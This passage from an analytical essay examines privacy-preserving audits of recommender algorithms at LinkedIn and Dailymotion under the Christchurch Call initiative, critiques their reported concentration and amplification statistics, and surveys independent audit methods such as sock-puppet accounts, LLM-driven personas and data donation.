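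Manual review takes staff time for every request. *OpenMined*, an entry in the UK government's Portfolio of AI Assurance Tools, lists it as a benefit to companies that staff can review code at their own pace, but this means auditors don't know when they will get an answer. Automatic rules take more work at the start because the company must decide what to allow before it has seen any queries, but a permitted query then takes only as long as its code takes to run. The same entry describes manual review as a way for companies to get comfortable with the technology and automatic rules as the way to handle more audits.

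The biggest difference appears when a result leaves the auditor with a question nobody planned for. Suppose impressions of violent content among under-18s tripled one weekend, and the auditor wants to know if a single video was responsible. Under manual review, the auditor has to write and explain a new request, then wait again. The reviewer might refuse, but might also know that the platform's logging broke that weekend, or agree to release a field that wasn't in the original plan.

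Under automatic rules, the auditor can run the query immediately if the rules allow queries by date and by video. If they don't, no reviewer can make an exception, and the auditor has to wait until someone at the company changes the rules. Follow-up queries also use up the budget. If it covers ten queries of a given precision and the audit plan needs eight, the auditor can follow up two unexpected findings. Software can be fairly flexible within its rules, and Wagh and colleagues attach a language model to each of their sample policies to interpret unfamiliar requests. That would speed up some decisions, but it also brings back the risk of mistaken judgements that comes with a reviewer.

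LinkedIn chose an automatically enforced privacy budget, while Dailymotion's staff reviewed each query by hand. LinkedIn already had experience with such budgets. Rogers, Subramaniam and colleagues (2020), in *LinkedIn's Audience Engagements API*, describe a service they built that enforces one for marketing analysts who query data on its members. The UK government's entry describes an automatic budget for the whole pilot, but Wagh and colleagues, who give more detail, report that the two companies made different choices.

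### The LinkedIn audit

LinkedIn supplied records of about 70 million feed-ranking events. According to OpenDP, the project that developed the audit's differential-privacy software, each row was the top-ranked post in one user's feed for one session. The records covered 18 industry categories, along with education and exposure to job advertisements. Four auditors, three in the US and one in the UK, queried the records remotely to find out whether viewing activity was skewed between industries and whether the choice of ranking algorithm affected which job advertisements people saw.

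The main finding compares each industry's share of LinkedIn posts with its share of US employment, as measured by the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Technology, finance and law were over-represented by a factor of two to three, while service and government sectors were under-represented by similar factors.

Wagh and colleagues describe this both as a skew in "platform participation" and as evidence that their system can uncover "subtle algorithmic biases". The first description fits the data much better. Suppose technology workers make up 5% of US employees but write 12% of the posts on LinkedIn, because more of them have accounts and they post more often. A ranker that picked posts at random would give them 12% of the top places, which is 2.4 times their share of employment, without adding any skew of its own. If they wrote 15% of the posts and got 12% of the top places, the ratio would still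 be 2.4, even though the ranker was suppressing their posts.

To isolate the algorithm's effect, an auditor would have to compare the posts that reached the top with the other posts eligible for the same feeds, which a log of top-ranked posts omits. Employment figures are a reasonable baseline for a different question, whether LinkedIn reflects the US workforce, but only if the log is limited to US members.

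The audit also compared two of LinkedIn's own ranking systems, which comes closer to testing an algorithm. The Gini coefficient for recommendations was 0.31 ± 0.02 under the AI ranker and 0.28 ± 0.02 under the traditional one, and the top 10% received 25% and 23% of recommendations, respectively. The ranges for the Gini coefficients overlap, so the AI ranker may not concentrate attention any more than the older system did. Even a clear difference would be hard to interpret unless LinkedIn had assigned users to the two systems at random, as Twitter did with its chronological timeline.

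In this audit, outsiders were able to work with production records they couldn't see, although the mock data caused problems. That is the audit's main relevance here, since it didn't examine violent or sexual content.

Wagh and colleagues say the auditors couldn't have run their queries successfully without mock data. But LinkedIn's mock dataset was smaller than the real one, and its values followed a bell curve with few outliers, whereas the real data had long tails and many outliers. Code that worked on the mock data ran into unexpected problems on the real data, and the auditors had to send further requests just to learn what the real data looked like.

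A long tail can badly distort a differentially private average without causing an error message. The calculation needs a cap on each person's contribution because the noise must be large enough to hide the largest possible contribution. Suppose nobody in the mock data sees more than 40 violent videos a month, so the auditor sets the cap at 40. In the real data, 990 of every 1,000 viewers see 5 violent videos and the other 10 see 2,000. The true average is about 25, but the auditor gets about 5 because the cap excludes most of what those 10 viewers saw. Raising the cap to 2,000 would count their full exposure but make the noise 50 times larger.

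Wagh and colleagues don't say whether this failure occurred at LinkedIn. But it is the kind that matters most in an audit of violent content, because heavy exposure may well fall on a small number of people. A platform could reduce the risk by publishing a few statistics about the real distribution, such as its median and 99th percentile, before the auditors write any code. Mock data that reproduced the tail in detail would be more useful, but it could compromise the privacy of the people in the tail, who are the easiest to identify.

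### From Christchurch to AI models

On 15 March 2019 a terrorist killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed the attack on Facebook for 17 minutes. A government report later found that content he saw online had helped to radicalise him. Jacinda Ardern, then the country's prime minister, and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, responded with the Christchurch Call. Its members, which include 55 governments and 18 online service providers, promised among other things to examine whether algorithms lead people towards terrorist and violent extremist material.

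In 2022, Twitter looked like the most promising source of data for auditing recommendation algorithms. It had partnered with OpenMined and planned to first make its political amplification study replicable on synthetic data. It then hoped to open the actual data to protected queries, which could have let outsiders check one of the few studies with a randomly assigned baseline.

In September 2022 Ardern and Macron announced the Christchurch Call Initiative on Algorithmic Outcomes, a partnership between New Zealand, the United States, Microsoft and Twitter, with OpenMined developing the software. *Transparency Mechanisms for Social Media Recommender Algorithms*, a report on the OECD's AI policy site, traces the plan to earlier discussions with companies and governments about how to study recommenders. Microsoft pledged $500,000, according to OpenMined.

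Elon Musk took over Twitter the following month. The Spinoff's *‘Unknown territory’* reported that among the first people he fired was Vijaya Gadde, the general counsel who had welcomed the initiative on Twitter's behalf. Twitter then laid off members of the machine-learning ethics team that led the work with OpenMined. Gizmodo found posts from around half a dozen members saying the cuts had affected them. Victoria University of Wellington's *What does Elon Musk’s Twitter takeover mean for the Christchurch Call?* (2022) concluded that the entire team New Zealand had planned to work with was gone and that the work was unlikely to happen.

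The initiative went ahead anyway, though apparently without Twitter's data. Its first phase ended on 11 November 2023. The UK government's *OpenMined* entry lists deployments only at Dailymotion and LinkedIn, and Wagh and colleagues report audits only at those two companies. However, Beers and Toner mention a "similar" collaboration with Twitter during the first phase, and in 2026 OpenMined thanked Twitter/X for early funding and support. These accounts are compatible if Twitter helped develop the software but never gave the auditors access to its production records.

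The initiative published its technical report in 2024. In February 2025 it was one of 50 projects shown at the AI Action Summit in Paris, according to OpenMined's *Reflections on the 2025 AI Action Summit*. The Paris Peace Forum's *A Technical Solution for Algo-Transparency* (2025) says the participants "would like to scale the project into a global research network". The initiative's only known audits are still those at LinkedIn and Dailymotion.

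OpenMined's recent work has mostly concerned AI models. In 2024 it ran a trial with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, using a public model and public test questions. By August 2026 it was possible to test a proprietary model with private questions. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes how two outside organisations tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside secure enclaves, without seeing the model's weights or showing Google their questions. OpenMined's *Enabling Better AI Audits with Privacy‑Enhancing Technologies* (2026), the programme for an event in Brussels that November, puts the added running time at 5–7% for a very large model and includes a proposal for a European pilot.

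Recommender audits could also use enclaves, which can prove to an auditor that the platform ran the code they agreed on. The simplest PySyft configuration can't do this. An enclave can't prove that the platform loaded every impression, however. Beers and Toner suggest that future versions could include checks against companies deleting logs or swapping models before an audit.

### If the platform refuses

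Twitter's withdrawal shows how easily a voluntary arrangement can end, and companies can also refuse to join. Victoria University of Wellington noted in 2022 that Meta and TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, had stayed outside the initiative. Both run some of the largest recommendation feeds in the world. Audits that depend on consent will tend to cover the platforms that expect the least damaging findings.

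Beers and Toner acknowledge that every deployment so far has let the owner approve or deny every research question. They want legislation as a backstop and point to the proposed Platform Accountability and Transparency Act in the US, which would require social media companies to provide internal information to researchers whose projects the National Science Foundation had vetted. They also want auditors to have legal protection against account suspensions and lawsuits.

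On this view, the software and the law support each other. Companies object that a law compelling access would expose users and trade secrets. That objection is much weaker if researchers can get their answers without seeing any raw data. Companies that still refused would have to give another reason, which a regulator could judge.

This is a good answer to outright refusal, but once a law obliges the platform to run a query, the platform no longer really approves it. Only a safe way of running the code remains from the original proposal. The answer is also less effective against partial refusals. A company can accept an audit and then take months over each request, or leave the age column out of the dataset. The UK government's entry criticises custom APIs because they let companies define which audits are permissible. Companies keep that power if they approve each query, although they can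 no longer claim that supporting a new question would cost too much.

The claim that platforms agree to more when they keep control is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Two companies gave outsiders access to production logs, and one of them, LinkedIn, belongs to Microsoft, which was a partner in the initiative. Reddit has since begun a trial programme with OpenMined for access to Reddit data. Nobody has tested whether the same companies would have accepted a different arrangement. Most of the favourable accounts also come from people close to the project. Nine of the eleven people who wrote the paper by Wagh and colleagues list OpenMined as their affiliation, including all four who wrote the initiative's technical report.

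## What the Dailymotion audit measured and what it shows

Only one of the pilot's two audits, the one at Dailymotion, covered violent and sexual content. Jiahao Chen, Jack Bandy, Dave Buckley and Ruchi Bhatia wrote the initiative's 2024 technical report on both audits, and Wagh and colleagues summarised the Dailymotion design and results in an appendix a year later.

Dailymotion made 10 million recommendation records available for queries. The auditors used three fields: which of three algorithms made the recommendation, the view count, and the suggestiveness score. This score is Dailymotion's internal rating of a video, and it combines signals of violence and sexual content. According to Beers and Toner, the data also linked each video's ID, title and tags to how heavily the algorithm had recommended it.

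The four auditors who had studied LinkedIn also audited Dailymotion, again working remotely. One of them first produced descriptive statistics for both platforms so that the others could build on them, according to *Privacy-preserving third-party audits on Unreleased Digital Assets with PySyft*, OpenMined's entry in the UK government's portfolio of assurance tools. The auditors tested their code on mock data, and Dailymotion's data governance team reviewed every query by hand. The auditors wanted to find out whether the algorithms promoted suggestive videos at different rates and how evenly they spread recommendations over videos.

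### A range of scores is not a rate

Algorithm A, the main recommender, handled 77% of traffic and recommended videos with scores across the whole range. Algorithms B and C recommended only videos that scored below 0.5. This partly answers the question about rates, because A must have shown high-scoring videos more often than B or C, which showed none. But Wagh and colleagues don't report how often A recommended high-scoring videos, and we can't infer it from the range of scores, because the range would be the same whether A recommended one video scoring 0.95 or a million.

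Beers and Toner report a more reassuring finding, that Dailymotion's algorithms "do not disproportionately amplify highly suggestive content". They give no rate, no baseline and no score at which a video becomes highly suggestive. Their statement can still be true of an algorithm that covers the whole range. Suppose 6% of the videos eligible for recommendation score above 0.5, and B and C make the 23% of recommendations that A doesn't:

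| Share of A's recommendations above 0.5 | Share of all recommendations | Amplification by A | Amplification overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 3.1% | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| 7% | 5.4% | 1.17 | 0.90 |
| 12% | 9.2% | 2.00 | 1.54 |

All three rows fit the ranges that Wagh and colleagues describe. If Beers and Toner meant the algorithms taken together, their statement rules out only the 12% row. Because B and C show no high-scoring videos, A could show them up to 30% more often than the baseline without pushing the overall figure above 1. A viewer who got all their recommendations from A would then see more of these videos than the baseline predicts, even though the platform could truthfully deny amplifying them.

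The finding probably rests on the relationship between scores and view counts, which Wagh and colleagues show as a contour plot for each algorithm. If high-scoring videos had no more views than the rest, that would suggest the algorithms weren't favouring them, but it wouldn't rule it out, because a recommendation log normally contains only videos that the platform recommended at least once. Suppose 1,000 eligible videos score above 0.5 and 10,000 score below it. An algorithm recommends 900 of the high-scoring videos and 3,000 of the others, each 100 times. The plot would show no link between score and views, but high-scoring videos would make up 9% of the eligible videos and 23% of the recommendations, an amplification of 2.5.

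It also isn't clear what Dailymotion counted as a view. If a view means that someone played the video, the count depends on what viewers chose to play as well as what the algorithm recommended. An algorithm could then constantly recommend violent videos to people who rarely clicked on them, and the view counts would look ordinary.

### Why two algorithms stopped at 0.5

Wagh and colleagues think the cutoff suggests "intentional content segregation for brand safety or regulatory compliance". They infer this from the plot and cite no supporting statement from Dailymotion.

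Dailymotion's description of its recommender, last updated in August 2025, suggests several other explanations. The company uses different algorithms for the home feeds, the suggestions after each video and the search results. B and C may have served parts of the site where few high-scoring videos were available. Some partners that embed Dailymotion's player on their own sites choose which of their videos to put in the queue. If the log recorded those queues under B or C, the low range of scores could have come from a sports or cookery publisher that had no suggestive videos. The company also experiments with what it shows new users, so one of the algorithms could have been a test that drew on a small set of videos.

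Chance is a poor explanation for why B and C recommended no high-scoring videos. If each record is one impression and the three algorithms account for all of them, B and C made about 2.3 million recommendations. Even if only one recommendation in 10,000 normally went to a high-scoring video, B and C should have recommended such videos about 230 times. For zero to be at all likely, the rate would have to be nearer one in a million, and then the high scores in A's range would come from only about eight impressions.

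The best evidence for a deliberate filter is the shape of the cutoff, which Wagh and colleagues describe as sharp. It also falls at 0.5, an obvious place for an engineer to put a threshold. A difference in subject matter would more likely make high-scoring videos gradually rarer. But contour lines can make a gradual decline look like an edge, because the few videos beyond the outermost line don't appear. A filter still seems the most likely explanation. It could have been added for advertising, regulation, a partner's contract or the needs of a particular part of the site.

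If Dailymotion deliberately filtered B and C, it could presumably have filtered A the same way. The rate at which A recommended videos scoring above 0.5 would then show roughly how much suggestive material the company could have filtered out but didn't.

### Testing the concentration figures

The results on concentration are more precise. Wagh and colleagues report a Gini coefficient and a top-tenth share for each of two algorithms at each platform, but neither figure for Algorithm C. Any top-tenth share limits how high or low the Gini can be, so the two figures can be checked against each other:

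| | Reported Gini | Top-tenth share | Possible range of Gini | Gini with a typical long tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dailymotion, Algorithm A | 0.68 ± 0.03 | 75% | 0.65–0.90 | 0.78–0.83 |
| Dailymotion, Algorithm B | 0.44 ± 0.04 | 48% | 0.38–0.79 | 0.52–0.62 |
| LinkedIn, AI ranker | 0.31 ± 0.02 | 25% | 0.15–0.60 | 0.25–0.33 |
| LinkedIn, traditional ranker | 0.28 ± 0.02 | 23% | 0.13–0.57 | 0.22–0.30 |

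The lower limit comes from the Lorenz curve, which plots the running share of recommendations from the least to the most recommended video. If A's top tenth of videos has 75% of recommendations, the other nine tenths have 25%, so the curve must pass through (0.9, 0.25). The curve also starts at (0, 0) and ends at (1, 1), and it never becomes less steep because each video has at least as many recommendations as the one before.

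The Gini is lowest when the area under the curve is largest. A curve that never becomes less steep can't rise above a straight line between two of its own points, so the largest area comes from joining the three points with straight lines. The area under the first line is 0.9 × 0.25 ÷ 2 = 0.1125. The area under the second is 0.1 × (0.25 + 1) ÷ 2 = 0.0625. Together they make 0.175. The area under the diagonal is 0.5, so

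lowest Gini = (0.5 − 0.175) ÷ 0.5 = 0.65

For any top group, the same calculation simplifies to the group's share of recommendations minus its share of videos, which here is 0.75 − 0.10 = 0.65.

For the upper limit the area has to be as small as possible. The curve must stay on or above some straight line that touches it at (0.9, 0.25), and it can't go below zero. If that line has slope m, the smallest possible area is

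(0.25 + 0.1m)² ÷ 2m

The area under the line is smallest when m = 2.5, where it equals 0.05 and the Gini is 0.90. In that case, one video would have half of all recommendations, the next fifth of videos would share the other half equally, and the rest would have almost none. In the table's other rows, the line with the smallest area under it would pass above (1, 1). The upper limit on the Gini therefore comes from the steepest line that does not pass above that point, whose slope is ten times the top-tenth share.

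A's reported Gini of 0.68 is possible, but it is only 0.03 above the minimum. A distribution exactly at the minimum would have two flat parts, in which every video in the top tenth got the same number of recommendations and every other video got one twenty-seventh of that number. The variation inside the two parts accounts for anything above 0.65:

Gini = 0.65 + 0.075 × (Gini within the top tenth) + 0.225 × (Gini within the rest)

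If every video in the top tenth has the same number of recommendations, the Gini within the other nine tenths can be at most 0.13. At that maximum, if the counts were spread evenly from lowest to highest, the most recommended of those videos would have only about 2.3 times as many recommendations as the least recommended. If the videos in the lower nine tenths all have the same number instead, the Gini within the top tenth can reach 0.40.

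View counts on a large platform would normally vary much more than this. The last column of the table gives the Gini for two standard long-tailed curves, the Pareto and the lognormal, fitted to each reported top-tenth share. LinkedIn's reported Ginis fall between the two values. Both of Dailymotion's fall below both values, even at the top of the stated margins. Real data need not follow either curve, but a video platform with a few hits and many obscure clips would probably be closer to them than to two flat blocks.

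Several innocent explanations are possible, but nobody can tell which is right without the underlying counts. Many obscure videos may have had exactly one recommendation in the records, which would make the lower part of the distribution flat, though the top tenth would still need surprisingly few hits. The auditors may have calculated the Gini from grouped counts. A Pareto curve with A's top-tenth share has a Gini of 0.78, but the usual approximation from ten equal groups gives 0.72, because it treats all the videos in a group as equal. The two figures may also come from slightly different sets of videos.

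Noise could also have affected the figures, but accounts of the audit differ on whether Dailymotion's results were differentially private. Wagh and colleagues write that LinkedIn required differential privacy while Dailymotion relied on manual approval, but they then describe the computation of Dailymotion's Gini as differentially private. The UK government's portfolio entry describes an automatically enforced privacy budget for queries to both companies. OpenDP mentions a differential privacy requirement only for LinkedIn. Beers and Toner describe a review of the researchers' code and don't mention noise.

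The auditors may have written a differentially private Gini function for LinkedIn and reused it at Dailymotion, although Dailymotion hadn't asked for differential privacy and had set no privacy budget. That would fit most of these accounts. Wagh and colleagues don't explain whether the ±0.03 reflects added noise, sampling error or both. Differential privacy also usually involves a cap, which would lower the Gini if it applied to the most recommended videos. The Gini and the top-tenth share would then no longer match if the auditors calculated the share without the same cap.

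### What concentration means at Dailymotion and LinkedIn

Whatever the exact values, A's figures are well above B's, and their margins don't overlap. But A may not be more unequal across Dailymotion's whole catalogue. If the auditors counted only the videos each algorithm recommended, an algorithm that recommended a few videos equally often would have a low Gini coefficient even if it never recommended the rest.

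Suppose 1,000 videos are eligible, A recommends 800 of them, B recommends 100, and the reported Ginis cover only the videos each one recommends. Counting the unrecommended videos as zeros would raise A's Gini to 0.74 and B's to 0.94, making B much more concentrated than A. Wagh and colleagues don't report how many videos each algorithm recommended.

They call A's concentration "extreme" and LinkedIn's distribution "more equitable". On Twitter, Lazovich and colleagues found Gini coefficients above 0.95, and the top 1% of authors had about the same share as the top 10% of A's videos. Authors and videos are different units, but A's Gini of 0.68 is hardly extreme by comparison.

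The comparison with LinkedIn has a worse problem, because LinkedIn's unit of measurement is unclear. The unit for Dailymotion is clearly the video, but OpenMined describes LinkedIn content as spread more evenly "across users", which could mean the people who wrote the posts or the people who saw them. The unit could also be the post, since the records listed posts, or the industry, since the auditors sorted the posts into 18 industries. Each choice would give a different Gini. If the unit were the industry, for instance, the top tenth would be fewer than two industries.

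LinkedIn's records also held only the top-ranked post in each session. A post from someone with 200 contacts can't reach the top of many feeds, whereas Dailymotion can recommend the same video to everyone. If most LinkedIn posts in the data reached the top only once or twice, their counts would differ little. The low Gini might then result from how the platform works and how the records were selected, with little effect from the ranking algorithm.

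Even a fair comparison would provide little information about sensitive content, because the Gini coefficients cover videos of every kind. A's top tenth could consist of football highlights, or it could include most of the violent videos on the site. However, moderators who checked every video in A's top tenth would cover three quarters of A's recommendations. If they found nothing violent or sexual, at most 25% of its recommendations could be sensitive. This limit is loose, but it doesn't depend on the accuracy of the suggestiveness scores.

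Wagh and colleagues, most of whom are affiliated with OpenMined, present the audit as a demonstration of the system OpenMined built, and "striking" and "extreme" figures make the demonstration more impressive. They had no obvious reason to flatter or embarrass Dailymotion, but they did have a reason to show that remote queries produce interesting discoveries. This may be why the appendix gives so little space to less interesting explanations of the same patterns.

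### Viewers, violence and restricted videos

The auditors reportedly used only scores, view counts and algorithm labels, which describe videos or recommendations. The audit therefore measured inequality between videos, not between people. Its results would be the same whether every video scoring above 0.5 had gone to adults who sought such videos out or to teenagers who hadn't.

The auditors may have been closer to an answer about unequal exposure than their results suggest. According to the UK government's portfolio entry, the logs at the two companies included personal user information, though it doesn't list the fields. The algorithm labels might also have helped. If Dailymotion assigned algorithms by app, website or type of account, then only people who got A were recommended a video above 0.5. That would be a group disparity caused by the algorithm each person got, and finding it would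 have required a record of who got which algorithm.

The score also combines violence and sexual content, but Wagh and colleagues don't explain how, and the method affects which videos B and C could have recommended. Suppose a video of a beating rates 0.9 for violence and 0 for sexual content. If the score is the higher of the two ratings, it is 0.9, and B and C would have excluded the video. If the score is their average, it is 0.45, and B and C could have recommended it. With averaging, the 0.5 cutoff would have excluded videos that were moderately violent and moderately sexual while allowing some that were purely violent.

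This is a serious limitation for the Christchurch Call, whose main concern is violent extremist material. An algorithm that often recommended swimwear videos and never recommended violence could have the same distribution of scores as one that did the opposite.

The log is also likely to be missing restricted videos. If Dailymotion already kept restricted sensitive videos out of its recommendations in 2023, the log contained only videos that had passed this check, and the auditors couldn't see the platform's strongest measure against sensitive content. Suppose people upload 10,000 videos, 1,000 of them with high scores, and Dailymotion restricts 900 of them. The remaining 100 are about 1.1% of eligible videos. If the algorithm recommends them at the same rate as everything else, amplification is 1.0 relative to eligible videos but only 0.11 relative to all uploads.

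This omission makes Dailymotion look worse than it was. Leaving out eligible videos that the algorithm never recommended could make it look better, as in the earlier example where the true amplification was 2.5. The auditors couldn't correct for either omission without data on videos outside the log.

The exclusion also makes A's full range harder to interpret. If Dailymotion restricted its most sensitive videos, we might expect few videos with the highest scores to remain. Moderators may have reviewed the remaining ones and judged them harmless, or may not have reached them yet. The company may also have restricted videos on grounds other than the score. Depending on the explanation, A's high-scoring recommendations were either harmless videos that scored too high or sensitive videos that moderators failed to restrict.

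### The queries that were missing

Totals for groups of videos could have filled most of these gaps while revealing little about any viewer. To find A's rate, the auditors needed the number of recommendations each algorithm made in each tenth of the score range, from 0–0.1 up to 0.9–1. The number of different videos in each band would also have shown whether A's upper range consisted of thousands of videos or only a few. Narrower bands on either side of 0.5 would have shown whether B's and C's recommendations stopped there or just became sparse.

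For a baseline, the auditors could have asked for the same bands for every eligible video, including those with no recommendations. They could also have asked for the bands for every upload, with a column showing which ones Dailymotion had restricted and when. Comparing recommendations with eligible videos would have shown how much the algorithms amplified, and comparing eligible videos with uploads would have shown how much the restrictions had already removed.

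Repeating these counts separately for the violence and sexual signals would have shown which kind of content A was recommending. If Dailymotion considered the separate signals confidential, its staff could at least have said whether the score was an average, a maximum or something else.

To explain the cutoff, the auditors needed counts for each algorithm by part of the site, with partner-selected queues marked. They could also have asked the data governance team whether B and C had a filter, which might have been easy because the team was already reading every query.

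Reporting a few more points on each Lorenz curve, such as the shares of the bottom half, the top 1% and the top 0.1% of videos, would have resolved the doubts about the Gini coefficients. With the number of videos recommended and the number eligible, anyone could then have recalculated the Gini with or without the videos that were never recommended. For LinkedIn, a sentence defining the unit would have been enough.

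Only the query about people required records of individual viewers. For each age group and gender, and for each algorithm, it would have returned four totals: viewers, recommendations, recommendations of videos above 0.5, and viewers who got at least one such recommendation. These totals are enough to calculate each group's sensitive share and reach.

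## The case for audits the platform does not control

Only Dailymotion could have supplied those totals. AlgorithmWatch, a German nonprofit that investigates automated systems, wants auditors to be able to collect evidence themselves, from test accounts and volunteers. The company then can't reject their queries or leave columns out of the data, and auditors don't have to wait for a reviewer to check their results.

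Auditors who work independently of a platform record what appears on screen, so they can catch the platform's inaccurate claims about itself. AlgorithmWatch gives two examples from Facebook. In December 2019, a few days before a UK general election, almost half the British ads disappeared from Facebook's public ad archive. In January 2021, Facebook promised to stop recommending political groups, but it was still recommending them six months later. AlgorithmWatch credits The Markup, a news organisation that monitors Facebook independently, with tracking such broken promises.

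Outsiders can also pursue questions that a platform's staff might never think of. *AutoLike* (2025) describes work by Nigatu and colleagues, who used interviews and test accounts to study how YouTube in Ethiopia can recommend sexual videos to people searching for innocuous content such as TV shows.

### From a new account to a comparison

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether TikTok shows more violence to 15-year-olds than to 30-year-olds. They create 20 sock-puppet accounts for each age, all apparently in the same country, each with its own email address and browser session.

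The accounts then need a history of activity. In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (Pecher, Tuna and colleagues, 2026), each account spent a day searching for phrases on an assigned topic and watching matching videos, then 9 or 15 days on the main feed. Auditors should check that this training worked before they measure anything. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) did so by requesting recommended videos from TikTok's servers without playing them, because playing a video would have changed the account's profile. It excluded accounts that still failed the check after retraining.

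Next, software scrolls through each feed and saves what appears. Someone has to label the videos, which used to be the expensive part. Saffari and Pierri paid about $50 for a language model to label a tenth of their 36,971 videos. The auditor can then compare the sensitive share for the two ages:

effect of declared age = average share (age 15, behaviour π) − average share (age 30, behaviour π)

The behaviour π is the same in both terms, so any difference beyond chance comes from the platform's response to the birth date. Platform logs can't easily isolate this effect, because real teenagers and adults also watch different things. But the audit doesn't measure the disparity between real teenagers and real adults, which could be large even if declared age has no effect, for example if teenagers linger on fight videos and adults skip them.

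The auditor needs many accounts because feeds differ a lot by chance. Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, ran two accounts that did the same things at the same time. The two feeds were only 10% alike when compared by hashtag, down from 35% in an audit about three years earlier. An auditor who used one account per age would therefore find big differences even if TikTok ignored age.

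### How design choices change the answer

Auditors rarely know what a realistic account looks like. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2024), in *Auditing the audits*, tested how much this matters by simulating a platform like Twitter. They trained models on volunteers' data to predict likes and retweets, then built two timelines for each of 6,363 real accounts, one ranked by predicted engagement and one chronological. They could then see what auditors would have concluded if their accounts had followed fewer people or read fewer tweets.

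Audits miss much of the algorithm's effect when their accounts follow too few people. With accounts that followed between 10 and 100 others, the median tweet was 4.8 hours old in the ranked timeline and 2.8 hours old in the chronological one, so ranking made it 1.7 times as old. With realistic numbers of followed accounts, the ages were 4.5 hours and 47 minutes, a ratio of nearly 6. Three quarters of Twitter users followed more than 150 accounts, but the sock puppets in one earlier audit followed fewer than 60.

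Short sessions, by contrast, overstate how much the ranked timeline reduces the variety of authors. An audit of only the first 10 tweets would show 40% less variety in the ranked timeline than in the chronological one. With realistic session lengths, whose median was 30 tweets, the reduction was 30%.

Both effects depend on what share of the available posts an account reads. Suppose the accounts a sock puppet follows publish 40 posts between sessions, two of them violent. If the sock puppet reads all 40, 5% of the posts it sees are violent, however they are ranked. If it reads only the first 10, the violent share could be anywhere from zero to 20%, depending on the ranking. If it followed ten times as many accounts, and they published 400 posts, 20 of them violent, a session of 40 posts could be anywhere from zero to 50% violent.

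On YouTube, the last video watched affects recommendations more than the videos watched before it. Chandio, Dar and Nithyanand (2024), in *How Audit Methods Impact Our Understanding of YouTube's Recommendation Systems*, had each account watch 32 training videos and one "seed" video, then follow recommendations ten steps deep. They varied whether the training videos and the seed were obscure or popular. Changing only the seed altered the average views of recommended videos by 1.5 to 2.9 million more than the usual variation between identical accounts. Changing all 32 training videos altered the average by 0.8 to 1.8 million. Recommended videos also had fewer views at later steps, averaging 13.7 million at the first and 6 million at the tenth.

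Chandio and colleagues found that several ways of saving money made no significant difference, including using browser cookies instead of logged-in accounts and watching only part of each video. However, they had only four sets of recommendations for each option. When they cut viewing from half of each video to a quarter, the margin of error included an effect of 1.5 million views, as large as the smaller of the two seed effects.

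The shortcut on watching time would be a bad idea on TikTok, because Mosnar and colleagues found that watching time influenced recommendations there the most. Earlier audits had found that following a creator mattered most. Part of the disagreement may come from a fault that Mosnar and colleagues found when they requested their accounts' data from TikTok. The viewing histories were almost exactly right, but most accounts' likes and follows were missing. Ordinary accounts used only through the website had the same gap. An auditor who trains web accounts by liking videos may therefore be measuring accounts that TikTok treats as untrained. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) instead ran its sock puppets in TikTok's mobile app, which is harder to automate but closer to how most people use TikTok.

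### Accounts driven by language models

Older sock puppets followed simple rules, such as liking any video with a certain hashtag. Pecher and colleagues instead used GPT-4.1 to judge from each video's description and audio transcript whether it suited the account's assigned interests. If it did, the account watched the video in full, liked it and bookmarked it. The model identified the topic correctly for 95–98% of test videos, although many of these came from searches like "proof earth is flat" and were probably easier to classify than videos in a normal feed. The lack of visual input may not matter much for arguments about vaccines, but an account with the same design could fail to recognise a silent fight video and scroll past it.

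Morosini, Cen and colleagues ran the largest experiment of this kind, described in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026). They ran 1,120 accounts on X for 24 days around the 2024 US election. GPT-4o played 14 personas, each with a set age, gender, location and political outlook, and decided whether to like a post, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. Each persona had 80 accounts. Twenty showed X the persona's own details, 20 changed the birth date, 20 changed the gender suggested by the display name, and 20 changed the location suggested by the IP address. The instructions to GPT-4o stayed the same, so only the detail visible to X changed.

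Toxic posts made up 3.9% of the chronological feed and were 39% more common in the algorithmic one (95% interval 14–70%). The increase was 80% for left-leaning personas, with no significant change for right-leaning ones. Changing a persona's age, gender or location had no average effect that was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. But the effects differed between personas more than chance would explain. Of 252 separate estimates, 26 were significant at the 5% level, about twice as many as expected by chance. An audit that used one persona for each age group could easily have found a disparity, the opposite disparity or none, depending on the persona.

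Language models still imitate particular people poorly. In *PersonaAct*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) recorded two people watching short videos and asked a model to predict how long they would watch each one. Before training on each person's own history, the model was wrong by an average of 6.7 seconds for the first person, whose median viewing time was 5 seconds, and 19 seconds for the second, whose median was 7.3 seconds. Training cut the first error to 5.1 seconds and left the second almost unchanged, though the errors became smaller in proportion to viewing time. The two people liked 6.5% of videos, whereas Morosini and colleagues told their agents to respond actively to at least 20% of posts.

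### Evidence from real users

Auditors can record what real people see instead of imitating them. A volunteer installs a browser add-on, which reads the posts on the page and sends them to the auditor. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's add-on captured 16.7 million impressions from 739 active Twitter users in about 15 months. If volunteers give their age and gender, the auditor can calculate each group's sensitive share and reach directly. But most add-ons work only on a computer, so they miss what people see on their phones.

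Data donation can cover phones. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, people can ask a platform for a copy of their records. Volunteers download the file and pass it to the auditor, who looks up the videos and labels them. *AutoLike* cites a study by Zannettou and colleagues that used donations from 347 TikTok users. A file can cover months before the audit began, but the auditor depends on what the platform put in it. A viewing history may not list recommendations that the user never opened. Videos that the platform has since removed can also be impossible to label, which would make past exposure to violence look lower than it was.

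Small samples are a problem for both methods. If 347 volunteers were half men and half women, and 30% of the women and 45% of the men had seen a violent video, the 15-point gap would have a margin of error of about ±10 points. If 1% of users saw most of the violence, the sample would probably include only three or four of them.

Scraping, the automated collection of public pages, can cover far more posts, but it can't reveal who saw them. In an exposure audit, it mainly provides a baseline by showing what creators posted before the algorithm selected from it. AlgorithmWatch combined scraping with an add-on in its study of Instagram.

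### The Instagram study

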